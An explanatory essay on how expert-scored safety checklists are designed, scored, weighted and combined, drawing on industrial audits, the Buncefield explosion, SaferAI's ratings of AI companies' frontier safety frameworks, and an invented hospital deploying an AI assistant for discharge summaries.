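# Expert-scored safety checklists and how far to trust them when auditing AI deployments

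## What an expert-scored safety checklist is

An expert-scored safety checklist is a method for judging how safely an organisation runs something that can do harm, such as a chemical plant, a mine or an AI system. It lists a fixed set of critical safety factors, which are the conditions, practices and safeguards whose absence or poor quality would materially raise the risk of harm. An assessor, who may be an employee, a hired auditor or an outside expert, scores each factor on whether it exists and how good it is. The scores are combined into a total, usually with more weight given to the more important factors. The method appeals to managers mainly because they can compare the total with last year's or with another site's.

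### The audit and its two tasks

Assessors fill in such a checklist during a safety audit, a systematic examination of how an organisation manages safety. *Safety management systems* (Kuusisto, 2000), a Finnish doctoral thesis on the reliability of these audits, gives the audit two tasks. The first is to establish whether the organisation meets the legal requirements, and the second is to judge whether it uses the right kinds of methods and whether they work in practice. For example, if the law demands yearly safety training, a factory that holds the course every January complies even if half the night shift cannot follow the instructor's language. An auditor would notice this problem only by also checking whether the training works.

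Compliance is a weak test for other reasons too. Drury and Dempsey, in *Human Factors and Ergonomics/Audits*, a handbook chapter on inspecting workplaces, point out that many legal requirements are arbitrary or outdated, and that some serious hazards, such as highly repetitive arm movements, may fall under no standard. The gap is wider for new technology. *Auditing large language models* (2023), a proposal for examining AI models that produce text, separates compliance audits from risk audits, which explore open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. It argues that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance because the standards to comply with had not yet emerged. A scored checklist falls between the two. Its items are fixed in advance, as in a compliance audit, but the assessor must rate how well something works, not just confirm that a rule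 exists.

In Kuusisto's account, an audit has three stages: preparation, a site visit, and a report with a follow-up plan. On site, the auditors interview people, usually starting with top management and working down, watch the work, and read the records. They can write their own questions for each visit or use a ready-made tool with a fixed list. Some of these tools also include weights and a scoring system.

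Drury and Dempsey insist that an audit system is more than its checklist, since somebody must also choose what to sample, decide what to compare it with and report the findings. In their lighting example, the question is whether a work surface gets more than 750 lux (a measure of illumination). In some workplaces, the correct answer depends on where the auditor places the meter. They recommend that the auditor record readings at four points and compare them with the standard later.

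### From factories to AI

The earliest scored method in the literature appears to be one that R. F. Diekemper and D. A. Spartz published in 1970 in an American safety engineering journal. According to Bigelow and Robson's 2005 research review, *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*, it had 29 items in five sections, from organisation and administration to accident investigation. The assessor rated each activity on a four-step scale from poor to excellent, and the score was calculated from the weighted ratings. Few of the items concern machinery alone. The method rests on the idea, which Kuusisto finds in all modern accident models, that the ultimate causes of accidents are management decisions and organisational habits.

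Diekemper and Spartz measured what they called safety activity rather than safety results, because managers can explain away a bad accident rate and can even control the figure to some extent. Their reason is sensible, but a high score shows that a company does a great deal about safety without showing whether fewer people get hurt.

The best-known successor is the International Safety Rating System of 1978. DNV's *The history of ISRS* names the American safety specialist Frank Bird as its founder, and Bigelow and Robson trace the first manual to Bird's International Loss Control Institute. Kuusisto credits the system to the South African Chamber of Mines, but this looks like a mistake. (DNV, a Norwegian certification company, bought Bird's firm in 1991 and now owns the system.) Bird's system divided safety management into 20 elements and each element into short yes-or-no questions, 627 of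 them in the full fourth edition. These questions were much narrower than the 29 broad judgements Diekemper and Spartz had wanted. By the ninth edition, which DNV's *International Sustainability Rating System* dates to April 2019, the system had expanded well beyond workplace accidents to cover ten categories of loss, including security, energy and social responsibility.

An assessor auditing AI must first decide what to score. *Auditing large language models* divides auditing into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds a model, including its development process, its incentives and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the properties of the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product or service built on the model. An assessor can therefore score a developer's policies, as outside groups that grade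 AI companies already do, or a model's behaviour, or a single deployment. An AI deployment here means a system in use in a particular setting, together with the people, procedures and safeguards around it.

A score for one of these does not carry over to the others. A developer with exemplary policies can sell a model to a clinic that switches off the logging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent audits of the companies at the leading edge of AI. It leaves aside firms that only deploy other companies' systems, and accepts that deployment-level assessments are also needed to show how systems act in high-risk settings. It adds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model. The auditor of a deployment usually cannot audit the model and has to rely on someone else's work.

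### A hospital example

Take an invented hospital whose doctors use an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries. A discharge summary is the document that follows a patient home and tells the family doctor what the hospital found, what it did, which medicines the patient should now take and what needs checking next. An error in it can hurt someone weeks later, when nobody at the hospital is watching. The hospital bought the assistant from a vendor, and an auditor comes to examine the deployment on five factors:

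- **Clinician review before release.** A doctor reads each draft against the patient's record and corrects it before it leaves the hospital.
- **Testing on local records.** The hospital has tried the assistant on its own past cases, with its own abbreviations and mix of patients, and has not relied on the vendor's results alone.
- **Incident reporting.** Staff who find a bad draft have somewhere to report it, and somebody acts on the report.
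- **Access control.** Only the right people can open the drafts, and the assistant can read only the records it needs.
- **Fallback when the system is down.** The wards can still produce safe summaries, on time, without the assistant.

For each factor, the auditor assesses presence and quality. Presence is whether the factor exists, and quality is how well it is designed, used and working. If the hospital has written an incident procedure, incident reporting is present in at least that sense. Its quality is low if no nurse has opened the procedure, and higher if the procedure brings in a dozen reports a month, each with a named person to deal with it. Presence is usually easy to establish from documents, while quality takes interviews, observation and more of the auditor's own judgement.

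A score is the number that records such a judgement, for one factor or for the whole list. A factor's weight is its share of the total. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) describes the most common procedure, in which the assessor multiplies each factor's score by its weight and adds up the products. If clinician review carries twice the weight of access control, one extra point for clinician review raises the total as much as two extra points for access control.

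### How it differs from its neighbours

Most checklists never produce a score. Scriven, a philosopher of evaluation, ranks the laundry list lowest, since it is only a memory aid. A pilot's preflight list is stricter. The order matters, and nearly every item is necessary for a safe flight, so one failed item keeps the aircraft on the ground. Scriven calls the weighted and scored kind a criteria-of-merit checklist. Its items are combined into a total, so a strong item can make up for a weak one. In an audit of a clinical AI system, excellent access control could partly offset careless clinician review, even though access control doesn't catch dosing errors.

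A scored checklist also has to meet stricter conditions than a memory aid. A memory aid with a gap is still useful, but Scriven holds that a scored list must be complete or very nearly so, because otherwise something can score well despite being poor on a crucial point the list omits. The items also must not overlap, or the assessor will count the same merit twice. In the hospital example, a sixth factor called "human oversight" would largely repeat clinician review and give it more weight in the total.

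A performance test measures what a system does with a set of inputs. For example, a tester could run the assistant on several hundred old cases and count the drafts that leave out a medicine. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an evaluation, its term for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, and an audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination that can draw on both evaluation and verification. The test result can enter the checklist as evidence, under testing on local records, but neither the test nor the checklist can replace the other. Testing the assistant alone will not reveal that doctors on a busy ward sign drafts they have not read, and an auditor who spends the week reading policies may never learn that the assistant garbles insulin doses, which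 an afternoon of testing would have shown.

A risk matrix starts from possible harms. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other safety-critical industries, describes a table with one scale for how bad an outcome would be and another for how likely it is, typically with three to five points each. A risk's cell in the table determines its priority. The hospital's matrix would include "The summary omits a blood thinner", while its checklist would include clinician review, a safeguard against that outcome and many others. The matrix also ranks risks without adding them up, so two risks in the lowest priority class do not amount to one in the class above. A checklist total does require addition, so its designers have to justify adding the scores, which users of a matrix can avoid.

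A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Its writers start with a claim, such as that the assistant does not raise the rate of medication errors after discharge, and break it down into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a critic can inspect. The reasoning is specific to that deployment and open to challenge. With a scored checklist, whoever chose the factors and weights has already done most of the reasoning, and the assessor at the hospital relies on it. That makes the checklist much easier to repeat and lets people compare hospitals, but the assessor may not check whether assumptions that suited the designers' idea of a typical hospital hold at this one.

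### Reliability and validity

How far a score can be trusted depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency, and Kuusisto distinguishes the consistency of one observer on different occasions from that of two or more observers working independently at the same time. The second kind, inter-rater reliability, can't be assumed. In trials of the Diekemper and Spartz method, agreement between assessors ranged from no better than chance to nearly perfect. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its users say it measures, which here is safety.

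Reliability limits validity. If two auditors see the same evidence on the same day, and one rates the hospital's incident reporting as poor while the other rates it as good, at least one of them is wrong. A reader who sees only one of their reports cannot tell which. Agreement does not guarantee validity, though. Five auditors who count the signatures at the foot of the summaries will agree almost exactly, but may all be wrong about whether anyone read them.

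Validity is harder to establish, because nobody has an independent measure of how safe a hospital or factory really is to compare with the score. Bigelow and Robson use "content validity" to mean the extent to which the checklist covers everything it should, and "construct validity" to mean whether scores move with other measures as theory predicts. For example, workplaces with higher scores should have fewer injuries. Drury and Dempsey regard every method of establishing validity as open to argument. Experts who approve each item may share a blind spot, and injury figures depend partly on who reports injuries.

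Scriven's distinction between criteria and indicators explains much of the difficulty. A criterion is part of what makes a thing good, as accuracy is for a watch. An indicator tends to go with goodness, as a famous brand name does for a watch. Indicators are easier to check, but people learn to fake them once they know a rating depends on them. At the hospital, a correct summary that reaches the family doctor is close to being a criterion. The signature at the bottom is an indicator, which a tired doctor can add in two seconds without checking the summary.

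## Scoring whether a factor is present and how good it is

### One item, from question to score

A checklist's designer writes a question for each item, decides which evidence counts as an answer and describes what earns each score. The assessor then gathers the evidence, picks a score and writes down the reason. Mistakes can happen at any of these steps, and many happen during the design, before the assessor starts work.

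For the hospital's first factor, clinician review before release, "Does a doctor check each draft against the patient's record, and correct it, before it leaves the hospital?" is a better question than "Is there a process for reviewing drafts?" A policy document fully answers the second question but only part of the first.

The rest has to come from other evidence. Allford's *The process safety audit* reports a survey of large multinational companies that run hazardous plants. All of them studied documents and observed the work, and all but one also interviewed staff. Auditors of an AI deployment can also use its logs, which are automatic records of who did what and when. Documents show what management intended, which may differ from what staff do. In interviews, staff may describe the rule instead of what they usually do, and they may take more care than usual when they know an auditor is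 watching. Logs cover every shift, including the bad ones, but the auditor still has to interpret them. For example, a log can show that a doctor had a patient's record open for eight seconds, but the auditor has to judge whether that was long enough to read it.

An anchor is a written description of what earns a given point on a scale. For clinician review, a score of 0 could mean that no rule requires review and doctors release drafts without reading them. A 25 could mean that a rule exists but most checks are too hurried to catch errors. A 50 could mean that doctors check properly on only some wards, and a 75 that they check nearly every draft but slip at busy times. For a 90, the hospital would also have to measure how many errors its doctors catch. Without anchors, two auditors who agree on everything they saw can still give different scores, because one thinks of 50 as a pass and the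 other as a failure.

Suppose the auditor finds a policy that requires a full check of every draft. In interviews, four of six doctors admit they only skim the drafts in the evening. On the ward, the auditor watches one doctor sign nine summaries in four minutes. According to the log, the signing doctor never opened the patient's record for 70% of last month's summaries. The score is 25, because doctors rush the review that the policy requires. The auditor writes these findings next to the score so the hospital can dispute them and the next auditor can tell whether anything has changed.

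Real audits follow much the same steps. *The Forensic High and Intensive Care Monitor* (Gerritsen, Widdershoven and colleagues, 2022) tested a checklist that measures how far Dutch forensic psychiatric wards have adopted a model of care meant to reduce how often patients are secluded. Two auditors from other institutions toured each ward, interviewed a patient and several staff, joined the daily team meeting and checked patient files. Each auditor then independently scored every item and gave a short argument for each score.

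Even with all this, only 42 of the 69 items met the researchers' standard of agreement between the two auditors on at least 75% of the 15 wards. Items usually failed because their wording was unclear or not specific enough. The standard was also lenient, since scores one point apart counted as agreement on five-point items. On addiction care, for example, the auditors gave the same score on only 3 of the 15 wards, but the item passed because their scores were within a point of each other on 12. Gerritsen and colleagues then reworded items and spelled out the criteria for several scores.

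### A switch that was present and did not work

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. British regulators secured convictions against five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to the Health and Safety Executive's web page *Buncefield response*.

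The tank had two defences against overfilling. A gauge displayed the fuel level in the control room and set off alarms as the level rose. An independent switch, set above the alarm levels, was meant to close the pipeline valves if the fuel got that high. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' 2011 report on the underlying causes, describes how both failed. The gauge stuck, as it had 14 times in just over three months, and the switch did not operate.

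The tank's independent overfill switch was less than eighteen months old and was tested periodically. Its design included a test lever and a padlock to hold the lever in the working position. The firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch. An auditor who asked whether the tank had such a switch, or whether the site tested it, would have given full marks, even though testing was how the switch came to be disabled. To score the item correctly, an auditor would have had to understand the lever and inspect it between tests.

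Other safeguards at the depot were no better. The control-room screen displayed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. Head office's manual called for a list of safety-critical parts, but staff had put the site's list together with no real basis, and it was too inaccurate to guide maintenance. The site's safety report required a formal review whenever anyone replaced critical equipment, but nobody considered one when the new switch went in. The regulators judged that the explosion might well not have happened if the site had followed the manual.

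Independent auditors had examined these systems. The Competent Authority found that auditing and monitoring "focused on whether a system was in place", and that the audits did not check how good the systems were, whether anyone used them, or whether they worked. The auditors therefore scored presence but not quality. Allford cites a similar finding about BP, whose Texas City refinery had exploded earlier the same year. An independent panel concluded that BP's audits of its American refineries had focused on legal compliance and on confirming that the required management systems existed.

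Both findings come from investigators who already knew which equipment had failed, and the Buncefield team had more than four years to investigate. An auditor on a site visit has a few days and does not know which of several hundred safeguards will matter. We also can't tell from two disasters how many other sites had equally shallow audits and never exploded. The Buncefield auditors' 2004 report correctly called for competent supervision of high-risk contractors. Poor supervision of this kind led to the switch failure, and managers appear to have done little about the warning. Better scoring would not have helped if they had ignored the scores too.

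Still, it seems sensible for the auditor to ask to see important safeguards work. At the hospital, the auditor could plant a wrong dose in a few test drafts and count how many of the errors the reviewing doctors catch.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks

Outsiders who score AI companies have the same problem and far less access. They mostly see documents, above all the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will identify and manage severe risks from its most capable models. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, published a detailed scoring of these policies, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

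The 65 scoring criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible. Each criterion has a short list of things to look for. On risk tolerance, for example, the framework should clearly state the most risk the company will accept in each area, either as a number of deaths or as a described scenario.

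The scorers gave each criterion one of seven scores:

| Score | What earns it, in summary |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the matter |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partial treatment, with sparse and underdeveloped details |
| 50% | A structured approach and some evidence of implementation, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
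| 90% | Comprehensive detail, and implementation that appears complete, robust and mature |
| 100% | The highest possible standard in every respect |

The steps are smaller at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think that telling no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than drawing distinctions in the middle. The drawback is that a scorer who hesitates between "partially" and "moderately" addressed must choose between scores 25 points apart, and the researchers concede that the boundary is not always sharp.

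Vague promises such as "we may consider" score lower than firm ones such as "we will", because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do about a danger, so that others can hold the company to it. Google DeepMind's framework relies heavily on vague phrasing, which helps explain why it scored slightly below Meta's here, though other rankings put Google DeepMind ahead. For some criteria, a commitment to outside auditing can make up for a lack of firm promises, since an auditor could check what the company does.

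One researcher first scored the criteria for identifying, analysing and treating risks, and another scored those for governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This probably removed careless errors. But no two people scored the same criterion independently, so there is no way to measure how closely two scorers would have agreed. The team did publish more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can challenge any score.

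The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI just behind at 33%. The median was 18%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less. Nearly all scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk nobody has yet identified. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It came to 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying what its competitors had already written. The ceiling for governance was 75%, but the median was 20%, because few companies adopt the good provisions that exist. The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risks was 39%, because even the best provisions there are weak.

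The team chose aspirational criteria, based on what older high-risk industries do, and expected low scores from a young field. A score of 18% does not mean that a company is 18% safe, or that it has done 18% of what the law requires.

The first version of the study gave a range of 8% to 35% and a ceiling of 52%, so the revision published in 2026 hardly changed the results. The frameworks have changed more. Anthropic released a substantially updated version of its policy on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The study's highest score therefore applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

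### What the SaferAI scores measure

Stelling and colleagues state that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company can earn a good score for defining the capability level at which it will act, even if it sets that level too high to catch a dangerous model in time. It can also score well for promising an outside audit, even if it then hires an auditor who lacks the expertise or independence to do it well.

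This doesn't fit well with the anchors. A scale that only recorded presence would need two points, and this one has seven. The upper anchors also refer to implementation that appears "thorough", "robust" or "mature", which sound like judgments of quality. But the scorers read only the frameworks, and nobody can tell from a policy document whether a company has implemented anything. The scale can therefore grade how fully and firmly a company has written down its commitments, which is more than presence but well short of quality.

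Buncefield shows how large the gap between documents and practice can be. The depot's operator also had a document setting out its principles for managing major hazards, but the Competent Authority found that parts of it were "aspirational" and did not reflect conditions on the site. A scorer who saw only that document could have given it high marks for detail. In an AI example from Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the customary document on a model's tests and limits, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Scores can also be too low, since a company with careful staff but a thin policy will score badly.

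There is still a good case for scoring the documents, because regulators and journalists can hold a company to a public commitment, and judging every company on the same kind of document stops the larger ones from gaining marks by publishing more. The scores would be clearer, though, if the anchors described only what a reader can find in the document. A hospital choosing an AI vendor could use such a score to learn what the vendor has promised, but it would need an auditor with access to the company to learn whether the vendor keeps those promises.

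### Yes/no items and graded items

Graded judgements are hard to make consistently, so one remedy is to ask only yes/no questions. Two studies, one of clinical records and one of dining halls, allow a comparison of graded and yes/no questions. Both measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly.

In *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* (Injeyan, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2021), three experienced auditors each checked the same 24 patient files from a Canadian chiropractic college's teaching clinics against 61 items. They answered yes or no to 20 items, which the researchers called objective, and rated the other 41, called subjective, as "complete", "partially complete" or "absent". Agreement was higher on the objective items (82%, kappa 0.59) than on the subjective ones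 (70%, kappa 0.44), but not high enough to make the objective items dependable.

The results for single items suggest that the answer format matters less than the content of the question. Auditors agreed closely on whether a patient had signed the report of findings (kappa 0.81) but hardly at all on whether a file contained appropriate, specific and measurable goals (0.05). Both were yes/no items, but the second still required auditors to judge what counts as appropriate. Some graded items also had high agreement, such as whether the clinician had obtained and documented consent to a physical examination (0.94). The clinic's staff chose which items to make yes/no and picked the ones that looked factual, so the study can't separate the effect of format from the effect of content.

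Auditors can disagree even about whether a factor is present. For one yes/no item, they checked whether a form for exchanging medical information was present and complete. Agreement between auditors was only 35%, no better than chance. But when they reviewed the same files three weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answers 87.5% of the time. Each auditor seems to have had a consistent way of answering that differed from the others'. Injeyan and colleagues suspect that auditors searched the electronic records differently and that some paper forms had not reached the system. They recommend a guidebook and more training.

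The second, much smaller study, *Enhancing Food Safety and Infection Control in Mass Foodservice Operations* (Dufour, Pelly and colleagues, 2025), tested a 19-question checklist in athletes' dining halls at two Canadian sporting events and compared one pair of auditors at each. At the summer event, kappa was 0.47 for yes/no questions and 0.10 for questions on a percentage scale. At the winter event, it was 0.18 for yes/no questions and 0.22 for the scale. Only the 0.47 was statistically distinguishable from chance. The study had too few questions and auditors to show which format is better. The listed times of the paired audits are also more than an hour apart, so the two auditors may have seen rather different conditions.

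The auditors' comments are more useful than the kappas. One yes/no question was whether hot food appeared to be at 60°C or above. To answer it, some auditors asked for the temperature log, some saw staff take the temperature, and some looked for steam. The question was precise, but the checklist didn't specify what evidence to use.

Dufour and colleagues recommend moving towards yes/no questions, whereas Gerritsen and colleagues changed some three-option items to five-option ones when they revised their psychiatric checklist. The extra options let auditors make finer judgements, but they would also make agreement look better under Gerritsen and colleagues' own standard, which counts scores one point apart as agreement only on five-option items.

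### Whether easier agreement comes from asking less

Auditors agree about whether a document is signed because they only have to check for a signature. If a designer dropped every item with low agreement between auditors (a low kappa), the checklist would gradually turn into a list of forms, dates and signatures. Two auditors could score the Buncefield depot on such a list, agree on almost everything and miss the disabled switch.

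A stricter question can also be easier to answer consistently. If the dining-hall checklist had told auditors to put a thermometer in the food, as Dufour and colleagues in effect suggest, the auditors would probably have agreed more often, and lukewarm food that happened to steam would no longer have passed. Similarly, instead of asking whether a clinician's review is thorough, which is a matter of opinion, auditors can ask in what share of last month's cases the signing doctor opened the patient's record, or how many of ten planted errors the reviewers caught. Each of these questions has one answer, and both are about whether doctors really review the drafts.

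This takes more of the auditor's time, and it doesn't work for everything. A log can't show whether the hospital learned the right lesson from an incident. People can also fake a narrow measure, as they can Scriven's indicators. For example, a doctor who knows about the log can open the record without reading it. A sensible checklist would therefore record presence as a yes or a no, grade quality separately against anchors, and name the evidence for each. Readers could then tell whether auditors disagree about how good a safeguard is or about whether it exists.

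### The hospital's five scores

Here is how the hospital does on a checklist of that kind, using the same seven points as SaferAI but with anchors that refer to practice:

| Factor | Present? | Quality | Main reason for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician review before release | Yes | 25 | The policy requires it, but doctors rush it |
| Testing on local records | Yes | 75 | The hospital tested 400 past cases but has not repeated the test since the vendor's last update |
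| Incident reporting | Yes | 90 | Staff file about a dozen reports a month, and a named person follows up each one |
| Access control | Yes | 90 | The auditor's test account could not open a draft, and the logs show no improper access |
| Fallback when the system is down | Yes | 90 | In a half-day drill without the assistant, the wards sent every summary safely and on time |

The hospital scores five out of five for presence. But the quality column shows a serious weakness in clinician review, the only safeguard on the list that can stop a wrong dose in a particular summary from reaching the family doctor.

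## Weighting the factors and combining the scores

The hospital's auditor now has five quality scores, and the board wants a single number. Somebody has to decide how much each factor counts and how to combine the scores. Either decision can turn a pass into a fail, even if nothing at the hospital changes.

An "expert-weighted" total can mean two things. Usually it means that experts decide how much each factor counts. It can also mean that the judgments of experts who have been more accurate in the past count for more. A scheme can use either kind of weighting without the other.

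### The weighted sum and what it assumes

The usual rule is the weighted sum. If the scores are s₁ to sₙ, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, then:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose the auditor gives clinician review a weight of 0.30, testing on local records 0.25, and the other three factors 0.15 each. The hospital scored 25 for review, 75 for testing and 90 for each of the rest, so its total is 7.5 + 18.75 + 13.5 + 13.5 + 13.5 = 66.75.

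This sum makes sense only if equal differences in score mean equal differences in quality. The step from 25 to 50 has to represent as much improvement as the step from 50 to 75, though nobody has measured either. A second hospital might score 75 for review, testing and incident reporting, and 50 for access control and fallback, for a total of 67.5, slightly better than the first hospital's. But if the designer had numbered the same seven anchors from 0 to 6, the second hospital would get 3.70 and the first 3.85, which reverses the order. The auditors' findings are the same under both numberings, so a lead of less than a point is no reason to prefer either hospital.

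The weighted sum also assumes that an improvement in one factor matters equally whatever the other scores are. Suppose the assistant makes a serious error in 40 of every 1,000 drafts. If doctors go from catching half of these errors to catching 90%, the number they miss falls from 20 to 4. If the assistant makes only 4 errors per 1,000 drafts, the same improvement lowers the number missed from 2 to 0.4. The reduction is ten times as large in the first case, but the score rises by the same amount in both.

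Lastly, the sum lets strong factors make up for a total failure elsewhere. If the doctors stopped checking drafts, review would fall to 0 and the total to 59.25. The hospital could then rerun its tests on the vendor's latest version, raising its testing score to 90 and the total to 63. If the pass mark were 60, the hospital would pass with no doctors checking the drafts.

### Other rules, and floors

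A designer who finds that result unacceptable can combine the scores differently. The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, so a low score pulls the total down further and a zero makes the whole total zero. The strictest rule simply takes the lowest score. Here is the hospital under four rules, with a pass mark of 60:

| Rule | Total | Verdict |
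|---|---|---|
| Mean with equal weights | 74 | Pass |
| Weighted sum | 66.75 | Pass |
| Weighted geometric mean | 58.6 | Fail |
| Lowest score | 25 | Fail |

The rule for combining the scores matters more here than the exact weights. With the other four factors kept in the same proportions, the weighted sum would fall below 60 only if review had more than 41% of the weight.

The stricter rules also have faults. If the hospital reran its tests and raised its testing score to 90, its geometric mean would rise to 61.3 and it would pass, even though its doctors still rushed their reviews. The lowest-score rule would still fail the hospital, but it would give the same 25 to a hospital that scored 25 on every factor.

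A better remedy is a floor, a minimum score that a critical item must reach regardless of the total. With a floor of 50 for clinician review, the hospital would fail until its doctors checked drafts properly on at least some wards, and the board would know why. The auditor could still report the 66.75 as a rough summary.

Some industrial schemes set floors, or minimum scores. Bigelow and Robson report that in the mining version of Frank Bird's rating system, a mine needed at least 90% in every element to earn the top rating of five stars. But floors make individual scoring errors matter more. If a checklist had 20 floors, and a sound site had an independent 5% chance of failing each one by mistake, nearly two-thirds of sound sites would fail at least one. So it seems best to keep floors for the few items whose failure could cause serious harm on its own, and to write the anchors around those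 floors with particular care.

### Weights from accident records

The most obvious source of weights is the record of past failures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive tried using it for sites that handle dangerous substances. *Research Models of Safety Management of Onshore Major Hazards* (Hurst, Bellamy and Wright, 1992) describes the plan, and *Development and Application of a Structured Audit Technique* (Hurst and Ratcliffe) describes the resulting audit, STATAS.

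The researchers collected 921 failures of pipework and related equipment and 230 failures of vessels such as storage tanks. They classified each failure by its direct cause, such as corrosion, by the stage of the plant's life when the fault arose, and by the kind of safeguard that could have caught it. For example, 29% of the vessel failures began as design faults that a hazard study should have caught. Another 24% arose in normal operation, where a review of human factors (how people do the work and why they make mistakes) could have found the problem.

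Hurst and colleagues proposed using these percentages as weights, so that human factors in normal operation would carry 24% of the score for vessels. The auditor would score each area as a whole, so extra questions about an area would not change its weight. This avoids a flaw in checklists that award points question by question, where adding questions about a topic gives it more weight.

STATAS divides safety management into 20 combinations of five stages of a plant's life and four kinds of safeguard. The audit covers the eight that contribute most to failures, which account for 84% of the pipework failures and 83% of the vessel failures. Each of the eight has its own set of 40 to 80 questions, and the auditors rate what they find on a five-point scale. The percentages can also help rank the recommendations, though Hurst and Ratcliffe admit this is harder than it looks. In practice, the auditors'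 judgement and the company's pragmatism also affect the order.

Few other audit weights have this much evidence behind them. But a record of failures shows where safeguards are failing across an industry, not how much each safeguard matters. A safeguard that works almost everywhere would rarely appear in the record and so would get a low weight, even though a site that neglected it could be in great danger. The percentages also count failures equally, however much harm they did. They still depend on expert judgement, because the researchers had to decide how to divide up a failure that involved more than one safeguard. And a hospital that has just bought an AI assistant has no comparable record to use.

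Anderson's *European State-of-the-Art Research* describes a different approach, taken by a later European project called I-Risk. I-Risk uses auditors' findings to adjust figures, such as repair times, in a technical model of how a particular plant could release its contents. How much a management weakness matters then depends on the equipment it affects, so the method can handle interactions that a weighted sum ignores. It also takes a lot of work. The model produced more than 8,000 possible points to assess, which the team had to merge into fewer than 500 before it could audit part of a Dutch oil refinery.

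### Weights from expert judgement

Where there are no records, experts can supply the weights. *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out a careful way to do this, called the success likelihood index method. It estimates how likely a nuclear plant operator is to perform a task correctly, given conditions such as training and the time available. The method uses the same weighted sum as a safety audit, then converts the total into a probability that researchers can compare with real error rates.

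The judges first choose the conditions that affect the task. To weight them, they imagine a plant where every condition is as bad as it could credibly be. They give 100 to the condition whose improvement would help most, and weight the others relative to it. In a worked example, the quality of the operator's information gets 100, training 50, available time 30 and written procedures 20. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10.

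The judges then rate the actual conditions from 0 to 100. In the example, information gets 70, training 20, time 10 and procedures 50. The success likelihood index (SLI) is the weighted sum:

SLI = 0.50 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.10 × 50 = 46.5

The judges set the weights by deciding which of the five factors they would fix first if all were as bad as they could be in a real hospital. This method is worth copying because that question is easier to answer than a vague one like "How important is access control?" The judges must also keep their weights separate from their ratings, which *Quantification of Human Error Rates Using a SLIM-Based Approach* calls an important assumption. A judge who has just seen terrible training may be tempted to decide that training matters most.

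To turn the index into a probability, the method uses a calibration formula:

log₁₀(probability of success) = a × SLI + b

The judges find a and b from at least two tasks whose failure rates they know. In the example, one task fails once in 1,000 attempts and has an index of 80, while another fails once in 100 and has an index of 20. That makes a about 0.0000655 and b about −0.0057, so an index of 46.5 means roughly 6 failures in 1,000 attempts. The formula is unreliable far outside the range of the known tasks. Here, an index of 90 would give a probability of success greater than 1, which is impossible.

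Embrey and colleagues tested the method on 21 tasks with known failure rates, using eight judges. To save time, the judges set one group of weights for each of three broad types of task, rather than for every task. A good index should be high where failures are rare, so its correlation with the logarithm of the failure rate should be close to −1, but it was −0.47. When the researchers weighted every condition equally instead of using the judges' weights, the correlation strengthened to −0.60. It reached −0.71 after they also removed three tasks with inadequate descriptions.

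The researchers blame the grouping of the tasks, and they may be right. In an earlier pilot with six tasks, the judges weighted each task separately, and the correlation between the index and success was 0.98. The researchers also argue that weights from judges who know something about the subject should always outperform equal weights. But judges can be wrong about what matters, and this experiment did not test weighting each task separately. With only 21 tasks, the difference between −0.47 and −0.60 could also be due to chance.

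Another problem is that the test used the logarithm of the failure rate, whereas the calibration formula uses the logarithm of the success rate. A correlation with the first does not show that the formula gives accurate probabilities. In the worked example, using failure rates would change the answer from 6 failures in 1,000 to about 3.6.

In a later field study, judges assessed actions that operators would have to take in serious reactor accidents. For one action, seven judges disagreed widely about how much a condition called "role of operations" mattered, giving it weights from 0 to 80, but they all rated how good it was between 75 and 90. The disagreement hardly affected the totals. Replacing each judge's weights with equal ones changes every total by less than five points, because each judge gave most of the conditions fairly similar ratings. Weights make a large difference only when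 a site is good at some things and bad at others, as the hospital is.

### Points without a stated reason

Some designers do not explain their weights. The mining version of Bird's system awarded 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for compliance with the rules, as observed by the auditors. According to Bigelow and Robson, the manual apparently gave no rationale.

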